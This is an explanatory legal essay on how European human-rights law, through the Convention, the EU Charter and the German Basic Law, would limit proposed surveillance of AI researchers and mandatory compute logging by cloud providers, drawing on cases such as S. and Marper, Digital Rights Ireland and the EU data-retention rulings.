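# European human-rights limits on monitoring AI developers

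## What monitoring of AI developers has been proposed, and which European courts could review it?

Some researchers and campaigners who believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have proposed laws and treaties to halt the most dangerous work on it. Most proposals would check compliance by monitoring hardware, since training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of power. A smaller number would also monitor AI researchers, including their code, messages, employers and, in some versions, movements.

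A European state that adopted such monitoring would limit rights that courts enforce, among them privacy, confidential correspondence, free expression and freedom of research. Three sources of law matter most. The European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (the Charter) binds the EU's own bodies, and its member states when they apply EU law. Each national constitution binds its own state, and Germany's, the Basic Law, has an especially rich case law on surveillance. No European court has ruled on the monitoring of AI research, so lawyers can only infer the likely outcome from judgments on telephone records, mass interception, searches of company premises, the surveillance of employees and the freedom of universities.

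### Why some authors would monitor research as well as chips

AI systems improve through more computing power, better data and better algorithms, which are the methods developers use to build and train models. A limit on chips does not restrict the other two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that starts from this gap. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. Scher, Abecassis and their two colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose staff expect a catastrophe if anyone builds AI far beyond human ability with present methods.

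Their treaty would move every cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, about $500,000 worth in 2025, into a monitored facility. If unhindered research cut the computation needed threefold each year, a single H100 could do the work of those 16 within three years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and call the attempt "certainly not morally desirable". They therefore propose monitoring researchers partly to avoid having to monitor everybody. They also worry about sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design beneath today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, equal to two years of normal progress at once.

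A halt also becomes harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers. As computing power grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the frontier at which development was frozen, so the other side has less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, cooperation can last 18.9 months, and cheaper monitoring prolongs it. The figure depends on the values Gan assumed, but the direction of the effect explains why advocates of a halt keep asking for more and better monitoring.

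In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much research would fall below a limit on chips. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models of the time, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and worked out from the original papers how much hardware and computation each had taken. A team with no more than eight H100s could still have produced about half of them. The transformer itself came out of experiments on one machine with eight older chips. About half of the innovations on Barnett's list therefore fall below the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s and would not be subject to inspection.

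The estimate has weak points, most of which Barnett lists. Papers report successful experiments but not failures, so the true consumption was higher. The sample omits the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all work done on a model after its main training run. The hardware capacity behind a typical innovation has also roughly doubled each year, and on that trend the median would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone serious about the frontier must eventually use many chips and become easier to find.

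The amount of hardware that AI research needs matters legally because European courts ask, among other things, whether a less intrusive measure would work equally well. If frontier research comes to need large clusters, a government could monitor the clusters instead of the researchers. If it continues to need only eight chips, that alternative fails and the argument for monitoring people gets stronger. Scher also expects AI systems to take over much, perhaps all, of the research. Copies of an AI system are harder to detect than human experts, but monitoring them raises fewer legal objections.

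### The methods

Scher's paper, from June 2026, catalogues 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research, but does not specify which research to forbid. Eight would help find covert projects, twelve would supervise organisations that have declared themselves, five would check what known chips are doing, and three would keep dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Scher considers three kinds of violator: a state with a secret project, an established company that generally obeys the law, and a rogue academic or small group with few resources.

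Ten of the 28 deal chiefly with chips, models or workplace culture, or rely on voluntary whistleblowers. The other eighteen intrude on people's work, communications or lives. The table sorts them by kind of intrusion, because European case law differs between kinds. Scher's catalogue has no direct equivalent to the use of customer records, but several other authors propose it.

| Kind of monitoring | Methods |
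|---|---|
| Customer records | Identity checks and usage logs at cloud companies |
| Automated scanning | AI review of code; monitoring software on staff devices; scanning of what users ask AI models and what the models answer; review of training code; review of training data; classification of what chips are doing |
| Interception | Intelligence gathering on known high-risk people and organisations; intelligence gathering to discover unknown ones |
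| Tracking and interviews | Interviews with researchers and officials; lie detection; sting operations; controlled workplaces without personal devices |
| Inspections | International search warrants; resident auditors; compulsory records that inspectors can request |
| Registration | Review of research plans in advance; review of results before publication; signed statements of compliance from several employees |

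Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, whose records show who used how much and when. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that these companies verify the identity of every customer above a certain level of use, log that customer's activity and report anything suspicious, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a narrower version for American export controls. Twice a year, each provider would report the total computation per customer, calculated as the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the seconds of activity. A customer could split its work among several providers, so providers would probably have to share information.

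None of this requires anyone to read what the customer is doing, but it still raises legal doubts. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports the objection that identity checks conflict with privacy rules, and questions whether monitoring the content of cloud use on the necessary scale would be lawful. The intrusion also depends on whose machines the scheme covers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that monitoring could infringe privacy rights if it had to extend to consumer hardware.

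For organisations that have declared themselves, Scher prefers automated scanning. A program would read a laboratory's code, experiment logs and documents and report only that an item looked like forbidden research, so that inspectors would not see trade secrets. Companies already run monitoring software on staff devices, and Scher's proposal adds oversight by outside inspectors. Scanning what people ask AI models is a larger step. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so Scher concedes that this method would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant chips. In practice, that means reading the requests of very many users who have nothing to do with forbidden research.

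Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to help most against covert projects. The agencies would intercept communications, trace payments for chip rentals or recruitment, and use informants. Covert AI research would be harder to find than secret weapons programmes, because it leaves little physical trace beyond the chips and needs relatively few of them.

Other methods target individual researchers. Scher's list includes interviews, fake recruitment offers to catch people willing to join a secret project, and polygraphs, although Scher acknowledges that polygraphs have not been scientifically established as reliable and would use them only to prompt further investigation. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) went further, listing surveillance of key researchers' computers and tracking of their location and affiliation.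 It rated tracking personnel as free of technological hurdles. The obstacles are political and legal.

The inspections would follow arms-control practice. Scher suggests warrants for properties, files and computers, possibly approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted. One model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets states demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state. The inspected state cannot refuse, though no state has ever used this right. Auditors would also work permanently inside selected organisations, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. Under a registration scheme, researchers would submit their plans to the authorities before starting and their results before publishing. Scher sees advance registration mainly as a way to prevent accidental violations, but admits that it is hard to predict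 where research will lead.

MIRI's draft treaty shows how some of these methods would look as legal obligations. Its Article VIII covers research that would move AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect, and sorts it into a prohibited class and a controlled class that states must monitor. States could not assist prohibited research by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Article IX deals with verification. Each state would give a domestic agency the task of keeping in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishing violations and containing accidental discoveries. An international body would add further checks, for which the article gives three examples:

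- interviews with people who used to work on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas, which American and Chinese officials would conduct and the researcher's home state might oversee;
- monitoring of the same people's employment status;
- auditors from the United States and China inside selected high-risk organisations.

An earlier text, which MIRI put on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed monitoring the researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". The November 2025 version drops the whereabouts. This would make a large difference to a European court, because a list of employers reveals much less about a person's life than a record of their movements.

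The number of people Article IX covers depends on the meaning of "adjacent areas", which the draft leaves states to define. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Around a million people work for the relevant hardware companies, and tens of millions may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Monitoring only the technical staff of the top companies would be legally different from monitoring everyone with basic technical knowledge, even if the same article authorised both.

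Scher ends the 2026 paper by warning that, without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use the methods for political repression, the suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance, and well-meaning officials could damage lawful research by applying them badly. Scher regards whistleblowing as minimally invasive but says that some of the other methods would need "extremely careful implementation". In 2025, Scher and colleagues conceded that a government could abuse the tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends, but answered that the race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. Even if that is true, it is a reason to accept the risk and does not reduce it. They devote one sentence to safeguards, mentioning multilateral controls, narrow powers and transparency. European courts have dealt with safeguards against abuse for decades.

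### The three legal orders and their courts

The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950) requires states to secure its rights to "everyone within their jurisdiction", whatever their nationality. Article 8 protects private life, the home and correspondence, and Article 10 protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. A state may limit these rights if the limit has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as national security or public safety. A European state that helped American and Chinese officials interview researchers on its territory would therefore probably have to answer for its own part in the interviews.

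The European Court of Human Rights (the Strasbourg Court) hears complaints against states. Under Article 34, any person, non-governmental organisation or group of individuals may apply if they claim to be the victim of a violation. Private companies count as non-governmental, so both an AI company and its staff can apply. It is less clear whether public universities can, because state bodies cannot sue the state in Strasbourg. In March 2023, the law blog Strasbourg Observers reported, a narrow majority of the judges admitted an application from Croatia's public broadcaster, and a self-governing state university could try the same argument. Its professors can apply in their own names in any case.

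Applicants must first use the remedies in their own country and then apply within four months of the final decision. If they win, the Court declares a violation and may award compensation, but it cannot annul a statute. The state must comply with the judgment, supervised by a committee representing the member governments, and the monitoring law remains in force until it does.

The Charter contains similar rights and adds some that the Convention does not spell out, such as the protection of personal data and, in Article 13, academic freedom. Its reach is narrower, however. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 51* explains that the Charter always binds the EU's institutions, but binds member states "only when they are implementing Union law". According to the European e-Justice Portal, this usually means that a national measure puts an EU regulation or directive into effect. If the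 EU itself set up a monitoring scheme, beyond its existing powers to demand documents from makers of general-purpose AI models, the Charter would apply throughout. If a single member state did so, the Charter's application would depend on whether EU law already governed the activity. It often would, since EU data-protection law covers much of what companies do with records of customers and staff.

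The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, applies the Charter. People and companies rarely reach it directly, because the EU treaties let them challenge an EU law only under strict conditions, usually including that the law concerns them individually. Cases, including those brought by universities, ordinarily go through a national court, which suspends the case and sends a question to Luxembourg. The Court of Justice has stronger remedies than the Strasbourg court. It can strike down EU legislation, and when it finds that EU law rules out a national measure, national courts must refuse to apply that measure.

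In Germany, basic rights bind parliament, government and courts as directly applicable law. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *What is a constitutional complaint?*, any person can complain to the court that an act of public authority, such as a statute, official decision or judgment, has violated those rights. The court can declare a statute void, or overturn a judgment and send the case back, but it does not award damages. Article 19(3) of the Basic Law extends basic rights to domestic legal persons as far as the nature of the right allows. That covers a German AI company, but generally not an American parent company. State universities are public bodies and usually cannot rely on basic rights, but they can rely on academic freedom under Article 5(3).

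German law also allows a statute to be challenged without a victim. The current Article 94 of the Basic Law, reprinted in the Bayerische Landeszentrale für politische Bildungsarbeit's *Beilageblatt zum Grundgesetz*, lets the federal government, a state government or a quarter of the members of the Bundestag ask the German Constitutional Court to review a statute. This is useful when monitoring is secret, because the researchers may never learn that they were watched.

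The three systems overlap. A Charter right that corresponds to a Convention right has the same meaning and scope, and EU law may give more protection but not less. The EU has not joined the Convention, although Article 59 allows it to. In Germany the Convention ranks as an ordinary federal statute, but the German Constitutional Court uses it as a guide to interpreting the Basic Law. Since 2019, that court has applied the Charter instead of the Basic Law where EU law fully determines a matter.

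A researcher in Munich whose work computer must run government scanning software would normally begin in the ordinary courts, any of which could refer a question to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg if the case involved EU law. The researcher would then file a constitutional complaint with the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe, and after that apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

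An AI developer working in London or Zurich would have fewer steps to take in challenging a monitoring law. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and Switzerland belong to the Council of Europe but not to the EU, so the Convention binds them but the Charter does not. The Strasbourg court could review a monitoring law in either country, but neither would have to set its law aside if the Court of Justice found an identical German law incompatible with the Charter.

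## What must a monitoring law satisfy?

Courts in Strasbourg, Luxembourg and Karlsruhe apply much the same test when a state measure is challenged for violating a basic right. They first ask whether the measure interferes with the right. If so, they allow it only if a sufficiently clear law authorises it (legality), it serves a legitimate aim, it can help to achieve that aim (suitability), no milder measure would work as well (necessity), and the harm to rights does not outweigh the benefit (the balance, or proportionality in the strict sense).

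Under Article 8(2) of the Convention, an interference with privacy must be "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed aim, such as public safety or the prevention of crime. Article 52(1) of the Charter (European Union, 2012) requires a limitation to be "provided for by law" and to respect "the essence" of the right. Subject to proportionality, the limitation must also be "necessary and genuinely meet objectives of general interest". The Basic Law has no general clause on proportionality, but the German Constitutional Court derives the requirement from the nature of basic rights.

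### DNA on file: the test applied

In January 2001 English police arrested S., an 11-year-old boy, and charged him with attempted robbery. Two months later they arrested Michael Marper and charged him with harassing his partner. A court acquitted S., and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper after the couple reconciled. The police had taken fingerprints and cell samples from both and used the samples to make DNA profiles, which are numerical codes that identify a person. They refused to destroy any of it. A 2001 amendment let them keep such material indefinitely, and the English courts, up to the House of Lords, upheld the refusal. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), seventeen judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously ruled against the United Kingdom.

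The judges held that merely storing data about a person's private life is an interference, whatever anyone later does with it. They rejected the British government's argument that a DNA profile is like a barcode and that keeping one affects nobody unless it matches a crime scene. Cell samples contain information about health, and profiles can reveal family relationships and likely ethnic origin. Fingerprints reveal much less, and an earlier Strasbourg body had once found no interference in keeping them, but the judges held that keeping them was an interference too.

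The Court of Justice of the European Union took the same approach in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), which struck down an EU duty to store telephone and internet records. The court found that storing the records interfered with privacy whether or not the information was sensitive or had inconvenienced anyone, and that officials' access to them was a separate interference. A law that made cloud companies log their customers' computing and let an agency read the logs would therefore probably interfere with privacy twice, and the storage would count even if no official ever read the logs.

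The Strasbourg Court requires more than a statute. People must be able to find the law and, with legal advice if need be, foresee its consequences well enough to adjust their conduct. The law must also make clear how much discretion officials have. The British statute plainly allowed the police to keep the material, but it permitted use for any purpose "related to the prevention or detection of crime", which the judges found rather general. They wanted detailed rules on how long the police could keep data, who could see it and when the police must destroy it. They did not decide whether the law met this standard, because the same defects would count when they considered whether keeping the material was proportionate.

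Governments seldom have difficulty showing that a law has a legitimate aim. The judges accepted in a single paragraph that the database served to detect, and so to prevent, crime. A government that monitored AI research to prevent a catastrophe could very probably cite public safety as its aim.

The Strasbourg court does not test suitability and necessity separately. It asks whether a measure is "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it meets a pressing social need, rests on relevant and sufficient reasons and is proportionate. According to the government's figures, in September 2005 the national DNA database held 181,000 profiles that people could have had destroyed under the old law. Police had linked 8,251 of these to crime-scene samples from 13,079 offences, including 109 murders and 116 rapes.

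The judges noted that the figures did not show how many of the links had led to convictions. In most of the individual cases that the government described, the DNA had matched a sample from an earlier crime, so the police could have made the match without keeping an innocent person's profile indefinitely. The judges still accepted that the larger database had contributed something to fighting crime. An agency monitoring AI developers could expect the same scrutiny. Evidence that monitoring had uncovered violations would not be enough if a narrower scheme would also have uncovered them.

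The United Kingdom lost because its power to keep the data did not strike a fair balance between public and private interests. The judges were struck by the power's "blanket and indiscriminate nature". It applied regardless of the alleged offence or the suspect's age, it had no time limit, and no independent body reviewed whether keeping the data was still justified. It also treated acquitted people like convicts, although the police had to destroy volunteers' samples if asked. Scotland kept the DNA of unconvicted people only if they were adults charged with violent or sexual offences, and only for three years, which a judge could extend by two. England, Wales and Northern Ireland seemed to be the only places in the Council of Europe that kept such material indefinitely from anyone suspected of any recordable offence.

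A scheme for monitoring AI researchers, most of whom would never have been suspected of anything, could easily repeat these faults. A permanent file on everyone who has published on machine learning would have nearly all of them. A file would avoid the worst if it covered only people doing defined kinds of work, expired after a fixed period and was checked by an independent reviewer. No court has considered either kind of file.

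### Where the three courts differ

The European Court of Human Rights leaves national authorities some discretion, called the margin of appreciation. The margin narrows when a measure touches intimate matters and widens when European states have no common view. In *S. and Marper*, strong agreement among other states narrowed it. A government that monitored AI researchers could argue for a wide margin because no common European standard exists. Its opponents would cite the Court's holding in the same judgment that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technology bears "special responsibility for striking the right balance". A country that went first could probably not rely much on the lack of precedent.

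According to the Council of Europe's guidance on AI in law enforcement, states have a wide margin in choosing how to protect national security, but the Convention tolerates secret surveillance of citizens only where it is strictly necessary to safeguard democratic institutions. The state must also provide effective guarantees against abuse, since a secret surveillance system could destroy democracy in the name of defending it.

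The Court of Justice of the European Union normally applies a strict necessity test to limits on the protection of personal data. It held in 2014 that such limits must apply "only in so far as is strictly necessary". Because the records stored under the Data Retention Directive covered almost the entire European population, the court gave the legislature less discretion and reviewed the directive strictly. It accepted that fighting serious crime is of the utmost importance but held that this did not justify the directive by itself. The same reasoning would apply to a government that defended a monitoring scheme mainly by describing how bad an AI catastrophe would be.

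Germany's Federal Constitutional Court tests a law in four steps: legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balance. It is generous in the early ones. Its *Order of 8 October 2024* (2024) concerned a power of the foreign intelligence service to search international communications for signs of cyberattacks. The aim was legitimate, and the power was suitable because a possibility of achieving the aim is enough and the legislature may make its own forecasts. The power was necessary because no milder method would have produced comparable intelligence. Even the balance favoured the power in principle. But the law failed because it lacked a sufficiently clear rule for removing purely domestic communications, let officials delete the surveillance records too early and provided weak independent oversight.

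German law also contains a right to "informational self-determination", which would shape any register of researchers. It gives individuals the power, in principle, to decide who learns and uses their personal data. The Federal Constitutional Court derived this right from human dignity and the free development of one's personality in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), which concerned a planned West German census. Everyone would have had to answer questions about their work, education, housing and journey to work, or pay a fine, and officials could have passed many of the answers to other authorities.

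The judges were as concerned with behaviour as with secrecy. They argued that people who cannot tell what others know about them will try not to attract attention. Such people may stay away from a demonstration or a citizens' initiative if they expect the authorities to record their participation, and their absence harms democracy. The judges added that under automatic processing no data is insignificant any more, since an official can combine harmless items into a profile.

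The state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest, through a clear and proportionate statute that includes organisational and procedural safeguards. The court upheld the census questions on those terms but ordered additions such as written information about people's rights and early deletion of names. It declared three clauses on sharing the answers void. One let local authorities correct their residents' registers from the census. The other two let officials pass on data, without names, to ministries and municipalities, but citizens could not tell for what purposes. The court upheld a clause on sharing data, without names or addresses, for scientific research.

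Suppose an agency kept a list of AI researchers' employers, as MIRI's draft treaty would allow. Each entry would be trivial by itself, but combined with cloud accounts, travel bookings and publications, the entries would reveal a good deal about a person's life. A court following the reasoning of Germany's 1983 census judgment would examine that possible combination. The statute would have to state the list's purpose, and the agency could not share the list with the tax or immigration authorities without a separate, clear legal basis.

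The Federal Constitutional Court also held that a measure can stop being necessary over time. It accepted a full census because sample surveys still contained too many errors, but told the legislature to reconsider as statistical methods improved. If frontier experiments came to need thousands of chips, inspectors could find them through the hardware, and a German law that allowed monitoring of the researchers themselves might lose its justification for the same reason.

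### The essence of a right

Under the Charter's essence rule, no benefit can justify taking away the essence of a right. The rule goes back to Article 19(2) of the German Basic Law, which says that the essence of a basic right may not be affected in any case. The Convention has no such clause, although the Strasbourg Court uses a similar idea. In *Limits on Limitations*, a personal account of the rule, Koen Lenaerts (2019), the President of the Court of Justice, argues that every right has a hard core that the state may not touch for any reason, including national security. Courts should therefore check whether a measure takes the essence of a right before they weigh anything. A measure does so if it empties the right of content or calls its existence into question.

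Two data cases show when a measure compromises the essence of a right. The directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* covered telephone and internet records. It left the essence of privacy intact because it did not let anyone learn the content of communications, but it failed the ordinary proportionality test. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice examined a European Commission decision that allowed companies to transfer personal data to the United States, where authorities had generalised access to the content of communications and the people concerned had no legal remedy. The Court held that this compromised the essence of two rights, privacy and effective judicial protection. Lenaerts describes *Schrems* as the first time the Court struck down an EU measure on that ground.

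The rule that a law must respect the essence of a right may have little effect on how courts decide cases. *The Essence of Rights* (2019) surveys national case law and concludes that the idea is worth more as a symbol than as a tool for judges. Courts rarely find a breach and have avoided setting criteria for distinguishing the core of a right from its edges. The article describes an Italian health-care case in which an ordinary proportionality test would have led to much the same result. In a notable exception, Spain's Constitutional Court held in 1981 that a strike law had breached the essence of the right to strike, even though the law did not abolish strikes.

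The rule protecting the core of privacy probably matters only for the most intrusive monitoring of AI. Collecting logs of how much computing each customer bought resembles collecting the telephone records and should not violate that core. Giving officials unrestricted access to everything people type into AI models would look much more like the American access in *Schrems*, and a court that agreed would not consider the argument that the access helps prevent a catastrophe.

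### Defining restricted research

Monitoring needs a definition of the work it is meant to detect. A hypothetical clause might read, "research that advances frontier AI capabilities is restricted, as listed by a technical body". The clause's most serious weakness is legality.

Without the list, a researcher would have to guess what the words cover. Whether work "advances" anything depends on its result, which nobody knows beforehand. The engineers who devised the transformer, for example, were working on translation. The "frontier" moves from month to month, and a method that improves a small model may or may not work on a large one. Researchers who cannot tell in advance whether an experiment is lawful cannot adjust their conduct to the law.

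The list helps if it is complete. If the clause restricts only the listed techniques, a researcher can look them up, and the vague words just state the purpose. If the list only gives examples, whether other techniques are restricted still depends on the vague words. The invented clause can be read either way, and a careful court would count that ambiguity against it.

According to the European Court of Human Rights, no statute can provide for every eventuality, and the precision required of a law depends on its field and on the number and status of the people it addresses. A monitoring law that covered five thousand technical employees of large AI companies could use a technical definition, because those employees have legal departments to advise them. A law that also bound students and hobbyists would have to be plainer.

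The Federal Constitutional Court requires laws on secret data collection to be especially clear, because people who do not know that the state is watching them seldom sue, so judges get few chances to clarify a vague law. The Council of Europe explains that, under Strasbourg case law, a statute on secret surveillance must give citizens an adequate indication of the circumstances and conditions in which the authorities may use it. A law on covert monitoring would therefore have to define the restricted research and also state what degree of suspicion, and about whom, allows an agency to start watching.

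People can obey a list of techniques only if they can read it, but a precise public list of the techniques most likely to improve AI would also help anyone planning a secret project. Classifying the list would solve that problem, but would almost certainly fail the requirement that the law be accessible.

Legislatures may leave details to others, but there are limits on what they can leave to an unelected technical body. In the census case, the German Federal Constitutional Court did not require parliament to settle every detail itself, but it refused to leave the rules on deleting and separating people's identifying data entirely to officials' discretion. Article 80(1) of Germany's Basic Law is stricter about rules with the force of law. Parliament may delegate the power to make them only to the federal government, a federal minister or the state governments, and the statute must fix the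 content, purpose and scope of that power. A technical body could hold the power only if the statute allowed one of these delegates to pass it on. In the EU, Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the legislature delegate to the European Commission the power to change only "non-essential elements" of a law, and the choice of which research to restrict looks like an essential element.

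Pandemic law offers the nearest German precedent. In 2021 parliament imposed a night-time curfew and, in a separate provision, a fine for breaking it. Lawyers call such a penalty a blank provision because another rule defines the forbidden conduct. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) found both provisions specific enough. The ruling supports separating the penalty from the list, but gives less support for letting the technical body define the forbidden conduct, since parliament itself wrote the curfew rule.

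A better clause would put the criteria in the statute. It might restrict experiments that exceed a stated amount of computation and aim to make general-purpose models cheaper to train. A researcher knows the purpose and size of an experiment before starting it. The technical body would propose how the criteria apply to new techniques, and a minister would adopt and publish each entry with a starting date. The researcher could challenge an entry in court. Such a clause would still miss some dangerous work, especially if the technical body fell behind the research.

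### Can monitoring be suitable if small experiments escape it?

Barnett estimates that about half of the important innovations needed no more than eight leading chips. Opponents of monitoring could therefore argue that a scheme aimed at declared laboratories and large clusters cannot achieve its purpose and so fails the suitability test.

The case law gives little support to the argument that a monitoring measure is unsuitable because it has gaps or is not fully reliable. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, two of the Austrian applicants and the Portuguese government pointed out that the directive did not cover several methods of communication and that others allowed anonymity. The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that these gaps limited what data retention could achieve but did not make it inappropriate. In October 2013, according to the case summary on the website Judging the Charter,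 it had held that fingerprints in passports were an appropriate way to prevent passport fraud even though the method was not wholly reliable. The German standard requires only that a measure might succeed. The Strasbourg court accepted that the DNA database contributed to fighting crime, although the government could not prove by how much.

Still, a measure can fail at this step if it works against its own purpose. The Federal Constitutional Court called the plan to correct residents' registers from census answers unsuitable, partly because people who feared such uses would stop answering truthfully and make the statistics unreliable. An AI scheme might be open to the same objection if it relied on researchers to declare their projects and then used the declarations to prosecute them for other matters.

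Gaps in coverage matter again, and more, when a court weighs the benefits of monitoring against its interference with rights. A database that solves only some murders is still useful for each one it solves, but monitoring meant to prevent one catastrophe may be worth much less than its coverage suggests, because a single undetected project could cause the harm. Defenders of such monitoring can fairly answer that slowing secret projects still gains time, and that catching the large ones removes the best-equipped. But they would need evidence of how much time it gains, and the people under surveillance would mostly be those who had declared their work.

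Small experiments therefore strengthen the government's case that monitoring is necessary, since chip inspections would miss them, but weaken its case that monitoring strikes a fair balance. They make monitoring known researchers less effective and push the state towards watching everyone who owns a few chips. Courts ruled against both the British DNA law and the EU data-retention directive because they reached so many people with no link to any crime.

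## Could computing providers be made to keep records on all their customers?

The closest precedents for making cloud companies log their customers' computing are cases that the Court of Justice of the European Union has decided since 2014. They concerned laws that made telephone and internet companies store traffic and location data, which show who communicated with whom, when, how and from where, but not what they said. Most of these laws required general and indiscriminate retention, which covers every user, suspected of something or not. Governments lost most of the cases, but the Court has gradually accepted more exceptions, and a judgment pending in late 2026 could add a large one.

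### The rulings from 2014 to 2024

The EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 required providers to keep communications data for six months to two years to help fight serious crime. The Court of Justice annulled it in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), mainly because it covered almost everyone. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2025) list the other faults in *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks*, a briefing for the European Parliament. The directive did not define serious crime, require independent approval for access, or set different storage periods for different kinds of data. Its rules on security and deletion were too weak, and companies could store the data outside the EU.

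National retention laws survived that judgment, so people challenged them separately. In Sweden, where the law required six months' storage, the telephone company Tele2 stopped storing data within days of the ruling, and the regulator ordered it to start again. In the United Kingdom, the politician Tom Watson and others challenged a 2014 act that let a minister order storage for up to a year. The Court decided both cases together in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016). It relied on the 2002 ePrivacy Directive, which makes electronic communications confidential and allows only limited exceptions. The Court held that the directive ruled out general retention to fight crime, as in Sweden, because this made the exception the rule. A state could still order targeted retention, limited to certain people, kinds of data and periods. Police could see the data only to fight serious crime, and a court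 or independent body had to approve each request first.

*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned French and Belgian laws that required companies to store everyone's traffic and location data for a year. Several governments argued that EU law did not apply, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Court disagreed, because the laws imposed duties on private companies that handled personal data. But it accepted for the first time that a government facing a serious threat to national security could order such storage for a limited period. The French and Belgian laws went further by requiring it routinely.

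*G.D. v Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) arose from an Irish murder case. A court had sentenced G.D. to life imprisonment in 2015, partly on the evidence of telephone records kept under a 2011 act. The act required companies to store telephone data for two years and internet data for one. Ireland's Supreme Court believed that only general retention worked against serious crime, since police rarely know the culprit in advance. The Court of Justice replied that prosecutions depend on all the available methods of investigation, not on any single one.

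The judges also rejected the European Commission's suggestion that particularly serious crime could count as a threat to national security. Such a threat must be genuine and present, or at least foreseeable, whereas crime is a permanent risk. The Irish act was also at fault for letting a senior police officer approve the police's own requests for data. The Irish courts still upheld G.D.'s conviction later.

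Germany had tried to satisfy the Court with shorter retention periods. Under a 2015 law, providers had to store traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four. The law left out email, the websites people visited and calls to certain counselling lines. The internet provider SpaceNet and Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary sued, and in *SpaceNet* (2022) the Court held that even these periods were too long for data on practically the whole population, because a few weeks of records could still reveal a person's habits, movements and contacts.

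The Court became more lenient in 2024. France's copyright agency, then called HADOPI, sent warnings to people who shared films and music illegally. Rights holders gave it the IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections), and it sent internet providers several million automated requests a year for the names behind them. Illegal sharing is not a serious crime, so the earlier rulings seemed to forbid this. The full Court, which sits only in exceptional cases, held that storing everyone's IP addresses is not a serious interference if the law guarantees a "genuinely watertight separation" between them and other data, so that nobody can combine the data to learn about a user's private life.

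EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025), an analysis by a network of digital-rights groups, compares such a system to a black box in which an official enters an IP address and a time and receives only a name. The Court required independent approval only at the last of the agency's three stages, before the agency sends a case to the prosecutor, because by then it might have learned enough to draw conclusions about the person. EDRi doubts that internet providers separate their data in this way and expects some governments to cite the ruling while ignoring its conditions.

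### Which aims justify which records

The Court of Justice ranks public aims by importance, and the more a measure intrudes, the more important its aim must be. Protecting national security ranks highest, followed by combating serious crime and preventing serious threats to public security, and then combating crime in general. The Court summarised the permitted measures in the Irish case, and the HADOPI ruling later relaxed the rule on IP addresses. In the table, civil identity means a user's name, address and similar details, and a quick freeze is an order that stops a provider from deleting data it already holds.

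| Records | Least important aim that justifies keeping them | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | A serious threat to national security | The threat is genuine and present or foreseeable; the order is temporary but renewable; a court or independent body can overrule it |
| Traffic and location data of selected groups or places | Serious crime or a serious threat to public security | Objective and non-discriminatory selection; limited but renewable period |
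| Traffic and location data a provider already holds (quick freeze) | Serious crime or a serious threat to public security | A specific order for a set period, open to court review |
| Everyone's IP addresses | Serious crime; any crime if the law guarantees watertight separation | Limited period; strict rules on use |
| Everyone's civil identity | Any crime | Clear rules and safeguards against abuse |

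An agency may use stored data for the aim that justified the storage or for a more important one, but not for a less important one. If a government orders storage because of a terrorist threat, police may not search the data to investigate a murder.

Whether governments can require general retention of records depends partly on what they count as a threat to national security. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) reports that French prosecutors have affirmed such a threat continuously since 1994, and that the highest French courts have accepted general retention on that basis. This does not settle whether the danger from AI could also count as such a threat.

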